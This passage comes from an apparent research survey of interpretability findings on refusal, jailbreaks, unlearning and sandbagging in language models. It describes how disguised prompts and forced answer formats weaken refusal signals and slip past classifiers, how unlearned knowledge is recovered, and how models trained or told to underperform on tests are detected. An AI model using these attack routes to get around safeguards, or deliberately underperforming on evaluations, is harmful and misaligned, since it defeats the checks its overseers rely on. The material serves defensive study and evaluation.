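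In Qwen3-8B, the refusals stopped, but only one of 96 replies was accurate. The model named the wrong event in 39% of them, for example Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen, and gave the wrong date in another 20%. Frank concludes that in this model the direction carries facts about the topic as well as its sensitivity. Some tests used edits strong enough to garble the text, which may have reduced accuracy. A wrong answer after an edit to this direction doesn't show that the model lacked the right one, because the edit may have destroyed it.

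### In the attention or near the output

The Haiku and survey studies suggest that a model can lose an answer at different points. In Haiku, the letter of the right option often doesn't reach the end of the prompt, so the final logits don't favor it. In the survey models, if the readout is right, the final logits still rank a reasonable number above other numbers, but they rank a word that begins a refusal higher still.

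This distinction affects whether comparing the logits of possible answers can recover withheld knowledge. Suppose a survey model gives "I" a logit of 9, "3" a logit of 5 and "2" a logit of 3. Comparing only the logits of "3" and "2" recovers "3". If Haiku gives "A" and "B" a logit of 6 each, comparing them recovers nothing. Haiku's accuracy after a harmful statement would therefore be close to chance under the method that Zahraei and colleagues used, even though one change inside the model restores 93% accuracy.

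A refusal can start before the layers near the output where the answer can be read. In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) found a middle-layer head in Qwen3-8B that helps to trigger refusal but contributes less than 1% of the direct refusal signal at the output. Whether a model refuses can also depend on what happens after the first token. In the multilingual model studied in *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026), strengthening an early harm signal led to refusal only when the strengthening continued as the model generated its reply.

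The two studies' results may also differ because the models replied in different forms. Haiku's task called for a letter, so its refusal signal could only affect which letter it chose, whereas the survey models could write a refusal instead of a number. A model that can write a refusal might still disrupt its own attention as Haiku did, but the survey experiments did not test for this. Taking both kinds of measurement on one model, using the same questions with and without the option to decline, would show whether these are two mechanisms or one mechanism in two settings.

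## What jailbreaks do to the refusal signal

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. If safety training leaves a model's knowledge in place and adds a signal that suppresses it, a jailbreak only has to keep that signal from forming or from reaching the output in time.

To refuse, a model has to recognize harm, turn that recognition into a refusal signal, and act on the signal before it starts answering. Jailbreak attacks can interfere with any of these steps. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) cites earlier work in which some attacks weakened the harm signal, some drew attention away from the harmful request, and some reduced refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful.

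### A reply that begins too early

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces a partly successful jailbreak in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The prompt disguises the name of a weapon as a word puzzle and asks how to make the weapon. Haiku writes the name, gives a sentence of information, and then declines to continue.

Haiku writes the name without first representing it internally. Separate features each make certain letters more likely, and their contributions combine into the word only in the output. Haiku misspells it about 10% of the time. At this stage, the features that detect harmful requests have nothing to respond to.

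Even after the word appears, the two most relevant features reach only about 30% and 10% of their level for a direct request. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that Haiku had not yet connected the word in its own reply with "how to make" in the user's prompt. To test this, they strongly activated a feature for making the weapon at the position of that word. Haiku could then refuse immediately, so the ability to refuse was present but had not been triggered. Activating features for the weapon in general never raised the chance of refusal above 6%.

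The trigger for refusal appears when Haiku restates the request as it starts to answer. The features for making the weapon reach about 80% of their usual level, but Haiku has only about a 5% chance of starting a refusal there. Once the reply contains its first specific detail, Haiku almost always continues to the end of the clause or sentence. It then starts the next sentence with "However" and refuses. In the middle of a sentence, the pressure to stay grammatical and consistent overrides refusal, much as competing computations overrode correct answers in earlier sections.

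When the researchers switched off features that mark a new sentence but held the attention patterns fixed, Haiku mostly refused outright. When they let the attention patterns change as well, it kept complying. The start of a sentence therefore seems to matter mainly through its effect on attention, an important step that their method does not trace.

In a follow-up, *Life of an unsuccessful jailbreak*, Chen and Lindsey (2025) used a more transparent disguise, and Haiku refused. It also refused a harmless question, disguised the same way, about detecting the weapon, and wrongly described it as a request about creating explosives. Here, the pressure to finish a sentence prolonged the refusal, because once Haiku had begun to decline, it completed the sentence with something it would normally decline. Haiku did not seem to refuse because it recognized a request to make the weapon, and the known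 features did not capture most of the activity that caused the refusal. Since two such similar prompts produced refusals for different reasons, the traced jailbreak can't represent jailbreaks in general.

### Which signals other attacks weaken

*HARC* measured the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 3.1 during three kinds of successful attack.

| Attack | Harm signal after the prompt | Refusal signal after the prompt | Both signals during the answer |
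|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | Present | Weak | Strong |
| Rewording by another model | Weak | Present | Strong |
| Disguise as computer code | Weak | Weak | Moderate |

The signals return during the answer, which resembles what happened in Haiku. For the harm signal, though, this is partly a result of how the researchers defined it. They used the difference between activations on harmful and harmless replies, so the signal would probably rise whenever a model wrote harmful text.

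In the rewording attack, the refusal signal was present and the model answered anyway, which doesn't fit a simple account in which jailbreaks work by lowering that signal. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, found that each of six attacks, including this one, weakened the refusal direction in most cases, by up to 83%. The results may disagree because they averaged over layers, while the pattern in the table comes from one late layer.

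Attacks also affect individual attention heads differently. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Han and Li, 2026) compared requests that two Llama models refused with disguised versions that they answered. Attacks lowered the refusal-related output of some heads, mostly in early layers, and raised that of others in the middle layers. Steering the output of eight heads from the first group away from refusal made Llama 3 comply with 95% of requests it had refused. Doing the same to 21 random heads made it comply with 4%. This shows that weakening these heads is enough to prevent most refusals, but not that every attack works this way.

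The attacks weakened the surviving signals, though Yin and colleagues call them robust. In Llama 2, average activity in the middle layers was 44% lower under attack than for plain harmful requests, and in Llama 3 it was 28% lower.

### When the answer has to be a letter

A model can also skip refusal when the request isn't disguised. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, both with eight billion parameters, 3,668 multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security. They asked each question with and without its four answer options. Without options, Llama refused about 10% of the time and Qwen about 1%. When the models had to answer with a letter, they almost never refused, even on questions they usually refused without options. They answered these usually refused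 questions correctly about as often as the rest.

The researchers used a tuned lens, a version of the logit lens with a small trained correction for each layer, to find where in each model the answer was settled. In Llama, the probability of the right letter jumped between layers 15 and 18, while the probability of "I", which starts nearly all of Llama's refusals, stayed near zero. In the open form, the probability of "I" rose gradually from around layer 11. Qwen showed the same contrast, with the letter settled in layers 22 to 25.

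The refusal direction shows a similar difference. At layer 11 of Llama, the cosine similarity between that direction and activations on often-refused questions was 0.11 to 0.12 in the open form, but less than 0.04 in the letter form. For harmless prompts, it was about 0.03.

Epifantsev and colleagues then removed the ten heads that most directly raised the scores of the answer letters. On questions that Llama usually refused in open form, the probability of the right letter fell from about 77% to 64%, and the probability of "I" rose from under 1% to 5%. Removing random heads from the same layers changed little. The researchers conclude that selecting an answer competes with refusal.

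The result supports competition at the output, but it doesn't explain why the refusal signal failed to form. The signal was already weak at layer 11, before the model had settled on a letter, and the removed heads are in layers 24 to 31, too late to affect it. The ablation may not even have raised the logit of the refusal word, "I". Suppose the four letters together start with 98% of the probability, including 77% for the right one, and "I" starts with 0.75%. If removing the heads lowers every letter's logit by 2 and changes nothing else, "I" rises to 4.9% and the right letter falls to 68%, close to the measured values.

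The instruction to reply with only a letter seems to be the main cause. On often-refused questions with the options shown, adding it cut the probability of "I" in Llama from about 50% to 5%. Saying that the question was multiple choice had a much smaller effect. The ablation result covers only part of the behavior it is meant to explain, because refusal did not return in Qwen, or in Llama when the system prompt required a letter.

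### Why Claude lost the answer and Llama kept it

In the experiments by Goel and colleagues, Haiku also had to choose a letter, but it often chose the wrong one. Its results may have differed from Llama's because its prompts stated a harmful purpose. This activated Haiku's harm and refusal features, which disrupted the attention that normally retrieves the right option. The questions given to Llama stated no harmful purpose, and in the letter form the refusal signal stayed near its level for harmless prompts, so there was little to disrupt the answer.

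On this reading, the required letter keeps the model from refusing in words, and the strength of the refusal signal determines whether it still gives the answer. The two experiments also intervened on opposite sides of the competition between refusing and answering. The Haiku experiment weakened refusal, which brought back the model's answers, while the Llama experiment weakened the answer heads and brought back a trace of refusal.

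The models and questions differ too much to confirm this explanation. A direct test would be to ask one model the same questions with and without a stated harmful purpose, and require it to answer with a letter each time. If the explanation is right, adding the purpose should strengthen the refusal signal and reduce accuracy.

### Making refusal harder to switch off

If a jailbreak works by weakening one signal, developers can train a model to have several. Coalson and Hong find a direction that controls refusal, remove it, and train the model to refuse without it. They repeat this ten times, each time removing all the directions found so far. Across five models and six attacks, the attacks' average success rate fell from 28.4% to 1.6%. The best competing defense lowered it to 2.1%, and the gap between the two defenses could be due to chance.

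Removing all ten directions from the retrained Llama 3 raised its rate of harmful answers only from 0% to 1%. In a version whose training removed only the newest direction each time, the rate rose to 97%. The last five directions were barely active on any prompt, so the first model must also have learned to refuse in ways that the method didn't identify. Retraining also reduced average compliance with 50 harmless requests that merely look harmful, from 92.4% to 79.6%.

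*HARC* instead trains the model so that recognizing harm activates refusal, both after the prompt and during the answer. This cut the average success rate of four attacks on Llama from 43.0% to 9.2%, but the rate for requests disguised as code fell only from 35.0% to 29.0%. The model barely recognizes those requests as harmful, so the training has little to connect to refusal. Brief further training, which requires access to the weights, also undid the defense, as one would expect if the model still had the knowledge.

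Developers can also read the surviving harm signals directly instead of relying on the model to refuse. Yin and colleagues built a detector that does this without further training. On ten test sets, it scored 0.888 with Llama 3, where 1 means no missed attacks or false alarms. The model's own refusals scored 0.797. With Llama 2, the detector scored only 0.752. Such detectors fit the suppression account well, but they should struggle with attacks that leave no harm signal.

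### Blocking the output

A separate classifier can block a harmful answer whether or not the model refuses. Some systems combine such a classifier with probes that monitor the model's internal activity. Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026) developed both in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, where the classifiers judge a whole exchange. On the suppression account, the model may still know the answer, but we can't infer from this how easily an attacker can fool a separate classifier.

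In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on three Claude models that Anthropic protects with such classifiers. The classifiers don't rely on the model's refusal signal, and they blocked most of the jailbreaks almost every time. One automated method exposed a weakness in the classifiers by getting through on 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts, with less than a 5% loss of accuracy on separate benchmarks. Those success rates count every exchange the classifier allowed, which could include some in which the model itself refused.

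### The quality of released answers

Getting past refusal is of little use to an attacker if the answer is wrong. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers, mostly by instruction or training. They then applied eight jailbreaks and calculated

tax = (original accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / original accuracy,

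counting only replies that gave an answer. The tax reached 92% on mathematics for some attacks but was close to zero for others. Some attacks recovered nearly all of the original accuracy, so the models had kept the ability, and the losses under other attacks came from the attacks themselves.

Zhu and colleagues found that jailbreaks reduce the performance of stronger models less. Across 28 jailbreaks, the average loss fell from 33.1% in Claude Haiku 4.5 to 7.7% in Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting. Many of the jailbreaks use ciphers, and the weaker model often failed to decode the question. Losses were larger on questions that need more reasoning, and Opus 4.6's performance fell by 40% in a preliminary test on a longer task where it worked as an agent. But the method that got past the classifiers lowered Opus 4.6's benchmark performance by only 2%, so developers can't rely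 on jailbroken answers being poor.

If the suppression account is right, the best defense is to remove the knowledge itself, for example by filtering the training data. Redundant refusal and better detection make the knowledge harder to reach but leave it in the weights. Unlearning, which trains a finished model to lose particular knowledge, would share filtering's advantage only if it removed the knowledge instead of adding another signal that suppresses it.

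## Whether unlearning removes knowledge or silences it

Developers may want a finished model to forget private data, copyrighted text or hazardous knowledge. They could train a new model without the material, but that means paying for the whole training run again. Unlearning is meant to achieve the same result with a little extra training. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, consider unlearning successful if the model then behaves much like one retrained without the material.

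Most methods use a forget set, which contains text the model should lose, and a retain set, which represents what it should keep. One of the simplest methods, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training on the forget set, so that each step makes the model less likely to produce that text. Developers often add ordinary training on the retain set to limit the damage.

The loss in gradient ascent depends only on the model's output. Suppose the right answer has a logit of 6 because several components support it. Training can lower the logit to 0 by removing that support, or by leaving it intact and training one late component to contribute −6. Both changes produce the same output and the same loss, so testing the output doesn't show which one occurred. A model that stops giving an answer may still have the knowledge, as models that refuse to answer often do.

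### Two features on one axis

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, studied this problem in a network small enough to trace every contribution. Each input *x* is a list of 16 numbers, which give the strengths of 16 features. Each feature is absent (0) 90% of the time and otherwise has a strength between 0.2 and 1. The network compresses the list into four numbers and then tries to reconstruct it:

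*h* = *Ex*

output = ReLU(*Uh* + *b*),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The matrix *E* is the encoder, and *b* contains one adjustable constant, or bias, for each output.

The network has to represent sixteen features with four numbers, so some of them overlap. In the most informative experiments, the researchers gave two features, A and B, exactly opposite directions. If we ignore the other features, the network then stores only the difference *h* = B − A. It can output B when *h* is positive and A when *h* is negative. The table shows how three changes affect this simplified network.

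| Input | *h* | Normal outputs | Axis deleted | B's bias lowered by 1 | Absolute value of B's lowered score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only B, at 0.6 | 0.6 | A 0, B 0.6 | A 0, B 0 | A 0, B 0 | 0.4 |
| Only A, at 0.6 | −0.6 | A 0.6, B 0 | A 0, B 0 | A 0.6, B 0 | 1.6 |
| Neither | 0 | A 0, B 0 | A 0, B 0 | A 0, B 0 | 1 |

Deleting the axis removes both features. Lowering the bias silences B and leaves A alone, but *h* still contains the information about B.

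The trained networks behaved the same way. In 30 of them, deleting B's direction reduced the AUROC for detecting B to 0.499 (0.5 is chance) and more than doubled the error on A. Training B's output to stay low, with the encoder fixed, reduced the AUROC to 0.504 and left the error on A unchanged.

Samanta and colleagues then put back B's old bias in 100 silenced networks, and the average AUROC rose from 0.505 to 0.815. The bias is one number, the same for every input, so it carries no information about which inputs contain B. The networks must have kept that information. But at a threshold that gave about 1% false alarms, the restored output detected only 35.5% of the inputs containing B. Some errors are unavoidable, because B at 0.6 together with A at 0.3 produces the same *h* as B alone at 0.3.

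The intervention in the last column of the table, taking the absolute value of B's score, only appears to recover the feature. It makes the silent output active again, including on inputs that contain B. But in all 100 networks the output responded more strongly to A alone than to B alone, and it responds even when the input is empty. Its AUROC on ordinary mixed inputs was 0.159, much worse than guessing. Anyone who tested it only on inputs containing B would have seen the output rise and wrongly concluded that the feature had recovered.

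An output can also be close to zero and still informative. When the team replaced ReLU with GELU, a smoother function that doesn't cut off all negative scores, suppression reduced the typical size of B's output from 0.136 to 0.007, but the AUROC only fell from 0.853 to 0.851. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) describes a related problem in many leading unlearning methods, which seem to work mainly because the features in a model's last layer no longer match the classifier that uses them.

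### When silencing leads to erosion

Those experiments kept the encoder fixed, which guaranteed that the information would survive. When Samanta and colleagues let the encoder train at the same rate as the rest of the network, the length of B's contribution to *h* fell from 0.2 to about 0.002. Restoring the bias then gave an AUROC of 0.501, and the score of a linear probe on *h* fell from 0.867 to 0.511.

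The obvious explanation is that the penalty on B's output degraded B's representation. To test this, the team unfroze the encoder in the silenced networks and continued training them in three ways.

| Further training | Length of B's contribution | AUROC of linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2000 | 0.867 |
| The other 15 outputs, with B in the inputs | 0.0025 | 0.508 |
| The other 15 outputs, with B always zero | 0.2000 | 0.702 |
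| B's output only | 0.1756 | 0.882 |

Training the other outputs caused nearly all the damage. Once B's output is silent, B only adds noise to the other outputs. If each one-unit increase in B shifts another output by *v*, and B varies independently of the other features with variance *σ*², B adds *v*²*σ*² to that output's average squared error. Training reduces this error by shrinking *v*. A theorem in the paper extends this result to many outputs, assuming the rest of the network stays fixed.

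This erosion was incomplete. A more flexible probe, built from decision trees, detected a faint trace of B that the linear probe had missed. Its AUROC was about 0.72, compared with 0.93 before suppression. Adding noise about a tenth the usual size of *h* brought the probe down to chance.

A suppressed feature can therefore erode, but only if it keeps appearing in the inputs while the network trains on other things. Retain sets for language models usually leave out the hazardous text, so they are more like the condition in which B was always zero and its contribution kept its full length. If language models behaved like this small network, ordinary unlearning would mostly hide knowledge. Samanta and colleagues don't claim that they do, and hazardous knowledge is also much harder to delimit than one number in a list.

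### Flooding the model with noise

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), a method from 2024, targets activations instead of outputs. It trains a language model to make two quantities small:

‖*h*(*x*) − *cu*‖² on hazardous text

‖*h*(*x*) − *h*₀(*x*)‖² on other text,

where *h* is the activation at one chosen layer, *h*₀ is the original model's activation there, *u* is a random direction that stays the same throughout training, and *c* is a large number. The first term pushes activations towards a meaningless vector, and the second keeps them normal on everything else. A model can satisfy both by recognizing hazardous text and adding a large vector to the residual stream, without losing any facts.

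*Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* (2024) found this pattern in Zephyr-7B, a chat model trained with RMU to forget hazardous biology and cybersecurity. On hazardous prompts, activations suddenly became much longer at the start of layer 8, where the RMU training had been applied, and the model wrote gibberish. The rescaling step described earlier is one likely reason for the gibberish. If the added vector is ten times as long as everything else in the stream, rescaling shrinks everything else roughly tenfold before the next component receives it.

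The researchers estimated the noise direction for each subject by subtracting the original model's average activation from the unlearned model's. They then removed both directions while the model ran, the same operation that had stopped models from refusing. The model wrote coherent text again and recovered about 71% of its lost score in biology and 45% in cybersecurity. For example, if unlearning had cut a score from 60% to 30%, recovering 71% of the loss would raise it to about 51%.

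Two fixed directions can't contain the answers to a long list of questions, so the model must have kept much of the knowledge. But the rest of the lost score did not return. On one biology question, the original model gave a specific answer, and the repaired model replied that nothing of the kind was known. RMU may have done lasting damage by retraining neurons to produce noise where they once contributed to the right answers. Preliminary tests of that idea were inconclusive. The investigation took a few days, covered one pair of models, and did not compare the two directions with random ones.

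### Inside 23 unlearned models

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic extended this kind of analysis to public models trained with many different methods to forget cybersecurity knowledge. Each neuron in an MLP layer adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by the neuron's activation, so it acts like a steering vector that switches on in certain contexts. They compared neurons before and after unlearning to look for the changes that lowered a model's score. They conclude that most of the methods they tested seem to hide the knowledge.

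The main evidence comes from asking the same questions in two ways. The models had been trained to fail on WMDP-cyber, a set of 1,987 multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. When the models had to choose a letter, some scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. Shone and Dunlap then dropped the letters and compared the probabilities that each model gave to the full text of the four answers. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), 14 of the 23 unlearned models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

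"Most" is a more demanding standard than it sounds, because some of the original right answers were probably lucky guesses. Suppose a model knows the answers to a third of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest. It scores 50%, and a third of its right answers are luck. If it were retested on only the questions it got right, and guessed afresh, it would score 75% if it had lost no knowledge and 25% if it had lost all of it. A score above 50% would mean it had kept more than half of its knowledge. But a real model may guess the same plausible-sounding option both times, which would make retention look higher than it is. A model that never learned the subject would be a useful comparison.

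The analysis found two main ways of hiding an answer. In one, cybersecurity text acts like a backdoor trigger (a backdoor is a behavior that training plants in a model and that appears only on certain inputs). The text sets off a disturbance that scrambles the model's later computation, much as in RMU. The methods that looked most successful on multiple-choice questions worked this way.

Shone and Dunlap took models unlearned with two methods, K-FADE and CUT, and removed the single direction in which unlearning had shifted the activations. The share of questions for which the right answer ranked first rose from 32–47% to 72–84%. Before this change the models scored below half, so by the same measure they would not have been among the 14 that visibly kept their knowledge. The other nine models may have lost more of their knowledge, but a low score on this test is not enough to show that they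 did.

The other mechanism acts near the output. In models trained with gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO or TAR, the right answer seems to form partway through the layers and then fall behind other answers shortly before the final layer. These methods strengthened neurons that were already active on all kinds of text, typically by a factor of 3 to 50, and in TAR by a factor of hundreds. This is a crude way to block an answer, and unless the increase is limited to cybersecurity text, it should disrupt answers on other subjects too.

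In several models, resetting a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their state before unlearning was enough to make some correct answers rank first again. Those neurons were more likely blocking the answers than storing them, because facts usually involve more neurons. In a companion study, removing a single fact required changing between 44 and 273 neurons for 15 of the 18 facts tested. The reset could still, in principle, have put knowledge back, because it restores part of the original model.

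*Erase or Hide?* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that common unlearning methods create neurons whose negative influence hides the target knowledge. The paper proposes a method that discourages such neurons from forming, so that training has to weaken the knowledge itself.

*Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) seems to contradict this. It tested eight unlearning methods on three model families. RMU and TAR withstood simple changes to the prompt, but one such change raised ELM's accuracy to 57.3%. Accuracy measured from logits closely followed accuracy measured from replies, so the models were generally not just hiding answers through formatting.

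The mechanisms inside the models can explain why RMU and TAR looked robust. Rewording a question does not recover the answer if any text on the subject triggers the noise, or if the neurons blocking the answer are active on all text. Resistance to prompts therefore shows that the knowledge is hard to reach from the input, but it could still be in the model.

### Facts that return after more training

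Further training can reveal what knowledge an unlearned model kept, provided the new training data doesn't contain the answers. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger tested this in 2024, as 凤凰网 recounts. They fine-tuned models on some of the facts that unlearning should have deleted, then asked about other deleted facts that the models could not have worked out from the first group. Accuracy on the second group returned to 88% of its level before unlearning. If unlearning had removed those facts, training on the first group should not have restored them.

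Knowledge can even return by accident, when someone fine-tunes a model on harmless text for another purpose. Researchers had thought that this happens mainly when the new text is about the same topic. Yoon and colleagues argue that sentence form matters more. They used a model that had learned 4,000 question-and-answer pairs about 200 invented authors and trained it to forget ten of them. They then tried to bring back those authors' names with two kinds of harmless text:

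- other questions about the forgotten authors, such as where they were born
- questions that ask for a name in the same form, but about authors the model was supposed to remember.

The second kind of text consistently restored more names. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, for example, the first kind restored none, while the second restored some within a few updates. An answer counted only if it contained the exact full name. The names belong to fictional authors and did not appear in the second kind of text, so the model must have kept them through unlearning. This is some of the clearest evidence of suppression in the field.

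It also suggests that the model had learned to suppress answers to a particular form of question. If the forget set repeats one form, the quickest way to lower the score may be to stop answering questions of that form, and training on similar questions reverses this. Yoon and colleagues found that rewording the forget set in many ways before unlearning made the names less likely to return. The rewording also made unlearning faster and did less harm to the model's other abilities.

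Models can sometimes recover unlearned information without more training. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026), from Microsoft Research, describes a controlled study in which models passed standard tests of forgetting but revealed the information when given different questions and deliberately chosen prompts. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026) reports that the highest recovery rate in the study was 84.3% of tests, so typical rates may be much lower.

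A high recovery rate is weaker evidence that knowledge survived if the recovery method aims at the right answer. In *SAE Interventions are Unreliable*, Cui, Shen and Yang (2026) suppressed biology answers by holding certain sparse autoencoder features at fixed values while a model ran. They then searched for a small change to the residual stream that would restore the right answer without moving those features, and found one in 90 of 91 cases.

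The weights had not changed, so the knowledge was still there, and the result shows that controlling the chosen features is not enough to control the answer. But as a test for stored knowledge, the search has the same weakness as a mask trained on right answers, because it optimized each change to raise the correct letter's score. Searching for wrong answers would again be a useful control.

### Never learning it

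Filtering avoids the problem by removing the material before training. If the filter catches everything relevant, the result is the kind of model that unlearning is meant to produce. In 2025, researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data without text related to biological threats. They then fine-tuned these models on up to 300 million tokens of such text to see how quickly an attacker could teach them the missing knowledge.

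The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with defenses added afterwards. The researchers measured knowledge with a version of the WMDP biology questions that doesn't show the answer options, which makes it harder to answer by elimination. Filtering did not noticeably lower average scores on four tests of general ability.

The contrast with unlearning is sharper than the numbers alone show. The filtered models improved slowly even when trained on text about the missing subject, where they could learn new facts directly. In the unlearning experiments by Yoon and colleagues, a few updates on text about unrelated authors quickly brought back names that the text never mentioned. This is what one would expect if the filtered models lacked the knowledge and the unlearned models still had it but suppressed it.

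A model trained on filtered data can still use hazardous information that someone puts in the prompt or that a search tool retrieves, because it keeps the general ability to read and reason. Developers also have to decide what to exclude before they train, so filtering can't help with existing models, and correcting a mistake may require training again.

Anthropic warns that some abilities with both harmful and beneficial uses might be so entangled with general knowledge that neither filtering nor similar methods can isolate them. Removing enough text to prevent the harmful use would then damage the beneficial one too, just as deleting B's axis in the small network also deleted A.

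## Looking for hidden capability by disturbing a model

Developers have to check a finished model for dangerous abilities even if they tried to keep them out, and an ordinary test can miss an ability that the model doesn't show. A model is sandbagging when it underperforms on a test, either deliberately or because it was trained to. If a fragile mechanism inside the model is holding its score down, a random disturbance might break that mechanism and let the score rise.

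Tice and colleagues introduced this method in 2024. They added random noise to a model's weights, repeated a multiple-choice test at several noise levels, and checked whether the score rose. Noise should lower an honest model's score, because training has already tuned its weights to do well. A sandbagging model has to take an extra step, such as recognizing the test and choosing a wrong answer, and noise may disrupt that step before it damages the underlying ability.

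Researchers try out such tests on models that they know are sandbagging. The simplest way to make one is to tell a model to underperform. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) introduced a second way, training models to answer well if the prompt contains a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. With the password, researchers can see what the model can do, and then check how close another method gets without it. Tice and colleagues found that noise could raise the scores of both instructed and trained sandbaggers, while ordinary models tended to get worse.

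### The improvement ratio

The usual measure of success is

improvement ratio = (best accuracy at any noise level) / (accuracy without noise).

Suppose a model gets 40% of questions right without noise, and 42%, 50%, 31% and 12% at four increasing noise levels. Its ratio is 50/40, or 1.25.

Picking the best of several scores creates the same winner's curse as the searches for harmful heads. If a model normally gets 50 of 100 questions right, and each of five noise levels changes 20 answers with equal chances of helping or hurting, the best level will still gain about five correct answers on average, for a ratio of 1.10. The ratio also depends on the starting score. Ten extra points give a ratio of 1.5 from a start of 20%, but only 1.125 from 80%. Sandbagging lowers the starting score, so the same lucky gain produces a larger ratio in a sandbagging model.

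A model that deliberately picks wrong answers can also score higher just because noise makes its answers random. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) told Llama-3.3-70B to underperform on questions used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. It got 14.5% right, and noise raised this to an average of 24.7% over five trials. That is 1.7 times the original score, but guessing among four options would score 25%. The trials varied widely, so noise may have recovered real knowledge in some of them, but the average isn't evidence that it did.

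### What the noise has to break

Whether noise can reveal hidden capability depends on how the model lowers its score. In *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) examined this in three models with seven or eight billion parameters. They made some versions sandbag by instructing them to, some by locking them with a password, and some by using reinforcement learning to reward wrong answers whenever the prompt mentioned an evaluation.

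At each layer, they calculated a direction *v* of length 1 from the difference between average activations in honest and sandbagging runs, much as in the refusal experiments. Then, at a single layer, they replaced the sandbagging model's value along *v* with its average value *t* from honest runs:

*h*′ = *h* + (*t* − *h* · *v*)*v*.

In 28 of 33 versions, this closed at least 70% of the gap between sandbagging and honest accuracy, and the median was 96%. Tan and colleagues' explanation is that early layers write a signal to underperform, which a later layer reads and uses to determine the answer. The edit has to come between the two, because another layer can rewrite the signal after an earlier edit, and the wrong answer is already in the rest of the stream by the time of a later one.

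The edit failed in all 15 versions trained with circuit breaking, which here pushed the activations away from their original values at many successive layers whenever the password was missing. No single layer separates the signal from the answer in these models. They still answered well with the password, so the ability was intact.

Random noise is a poor way to cancel a signal along one direction. In a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, only about 1/64 of a random vector's length lies along any given direction, so noise strong enough to cancel the signal would change the rest of the stream far more. Noise is more likely to work by disrupting the step that recognizes the test or writes the signal. If that step is spread across many layers, disrupting one of them won't be enough.

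Tan and colleagues found that wrong passwords in the same format worked about as well as the real one on the password-locked models, so an auditor who guessed the format could unlock these models. Their single-layer edit is less useful to an auditor, because calculating *v* requires honest runs for comparison.

A model that follows an instruction to underperform may be favoring certain answer positions rather than avoiding right answers. In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, Cacioli (2026) gave three small models 2,000 questions with ten options each. Telling Llama-3-8B to underperform cut its accuracy from 38.0% to 21.7%, mainly because it chose certain letters more often. It chose E about half the time, and still did after Cacioli rotated the options. It then scored 72.1% when E was right and 4.3% when A was. If it had been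 recognizing right answers to avoid them, it would have scored low when E was right too. The other two models' scores barely changed when they were told to underperform.

Noise could raise a model's score by disrupting a habit of favoring certain letters. But honest models can also have this habit, so noise could raise their scores too.

### The auditing games

The hardest trial of these methods so far pitted two teams against each other. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, report the results from the UK AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to work out which were sandbagging without knowing how the red team had made them:

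- Cedar, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, imitated one with 8 billion on a wide range of tasks unless it saw a password.
- Oak, made from the same large model, underperformed only on hacking exercises that involved tools.
- Baobab was honest but overused double negatives and repeated the answer options. Oak had the same habits.
- Maple was honest but sometimes switched languages while reasoning.
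- Yew was the 8-billion-parameter Llama, padded with layers that do nothing so that it looked bigger.

In the first phase, the blue team spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, varying prompts and training probes on the models' activations. It classified one model correctly. It suspected all three honest models and concluded that Cedar was the only one it would be confident in deploying. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could train the models on up to 16 correct examples per task. This time it classified two correctly, Cedar and Maple.

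| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Found nothing suspicious in Cedar, but the honest models' quirks looked suspicious |
| Changing the prompt | Raised some honest models' scores more than Cedar's |
| Probes for deception | Gave Cedar high scores on many tasks, but also reacted to double negatives |
| Training on one correct example of the task | Restored both sandbaggers, but also raised some honest models' scores |
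| Training on an example of another task | Usually worked on Cedar, but not on Oak |
| Training the model not to refuse | Raised neither sandbagger's score |
| Adding noise | Raised some scores, with or without sandbagging |
| Inspecting sparse autoencoder features | Found some suspicious features, but might also have cast suspicion on an honest model |

The blue team could have done better with the same tools. It didn't trust the probes enough to act on their result for Cedar, and it ran out of time to train Oak on the hacking exercises, where training on one example would have raised the score by about 35 points. The last two rows of the table come from work done after the game, when everyone knew which models were sandbagging, so they are weak evidence of what a blinded team would have concluded.

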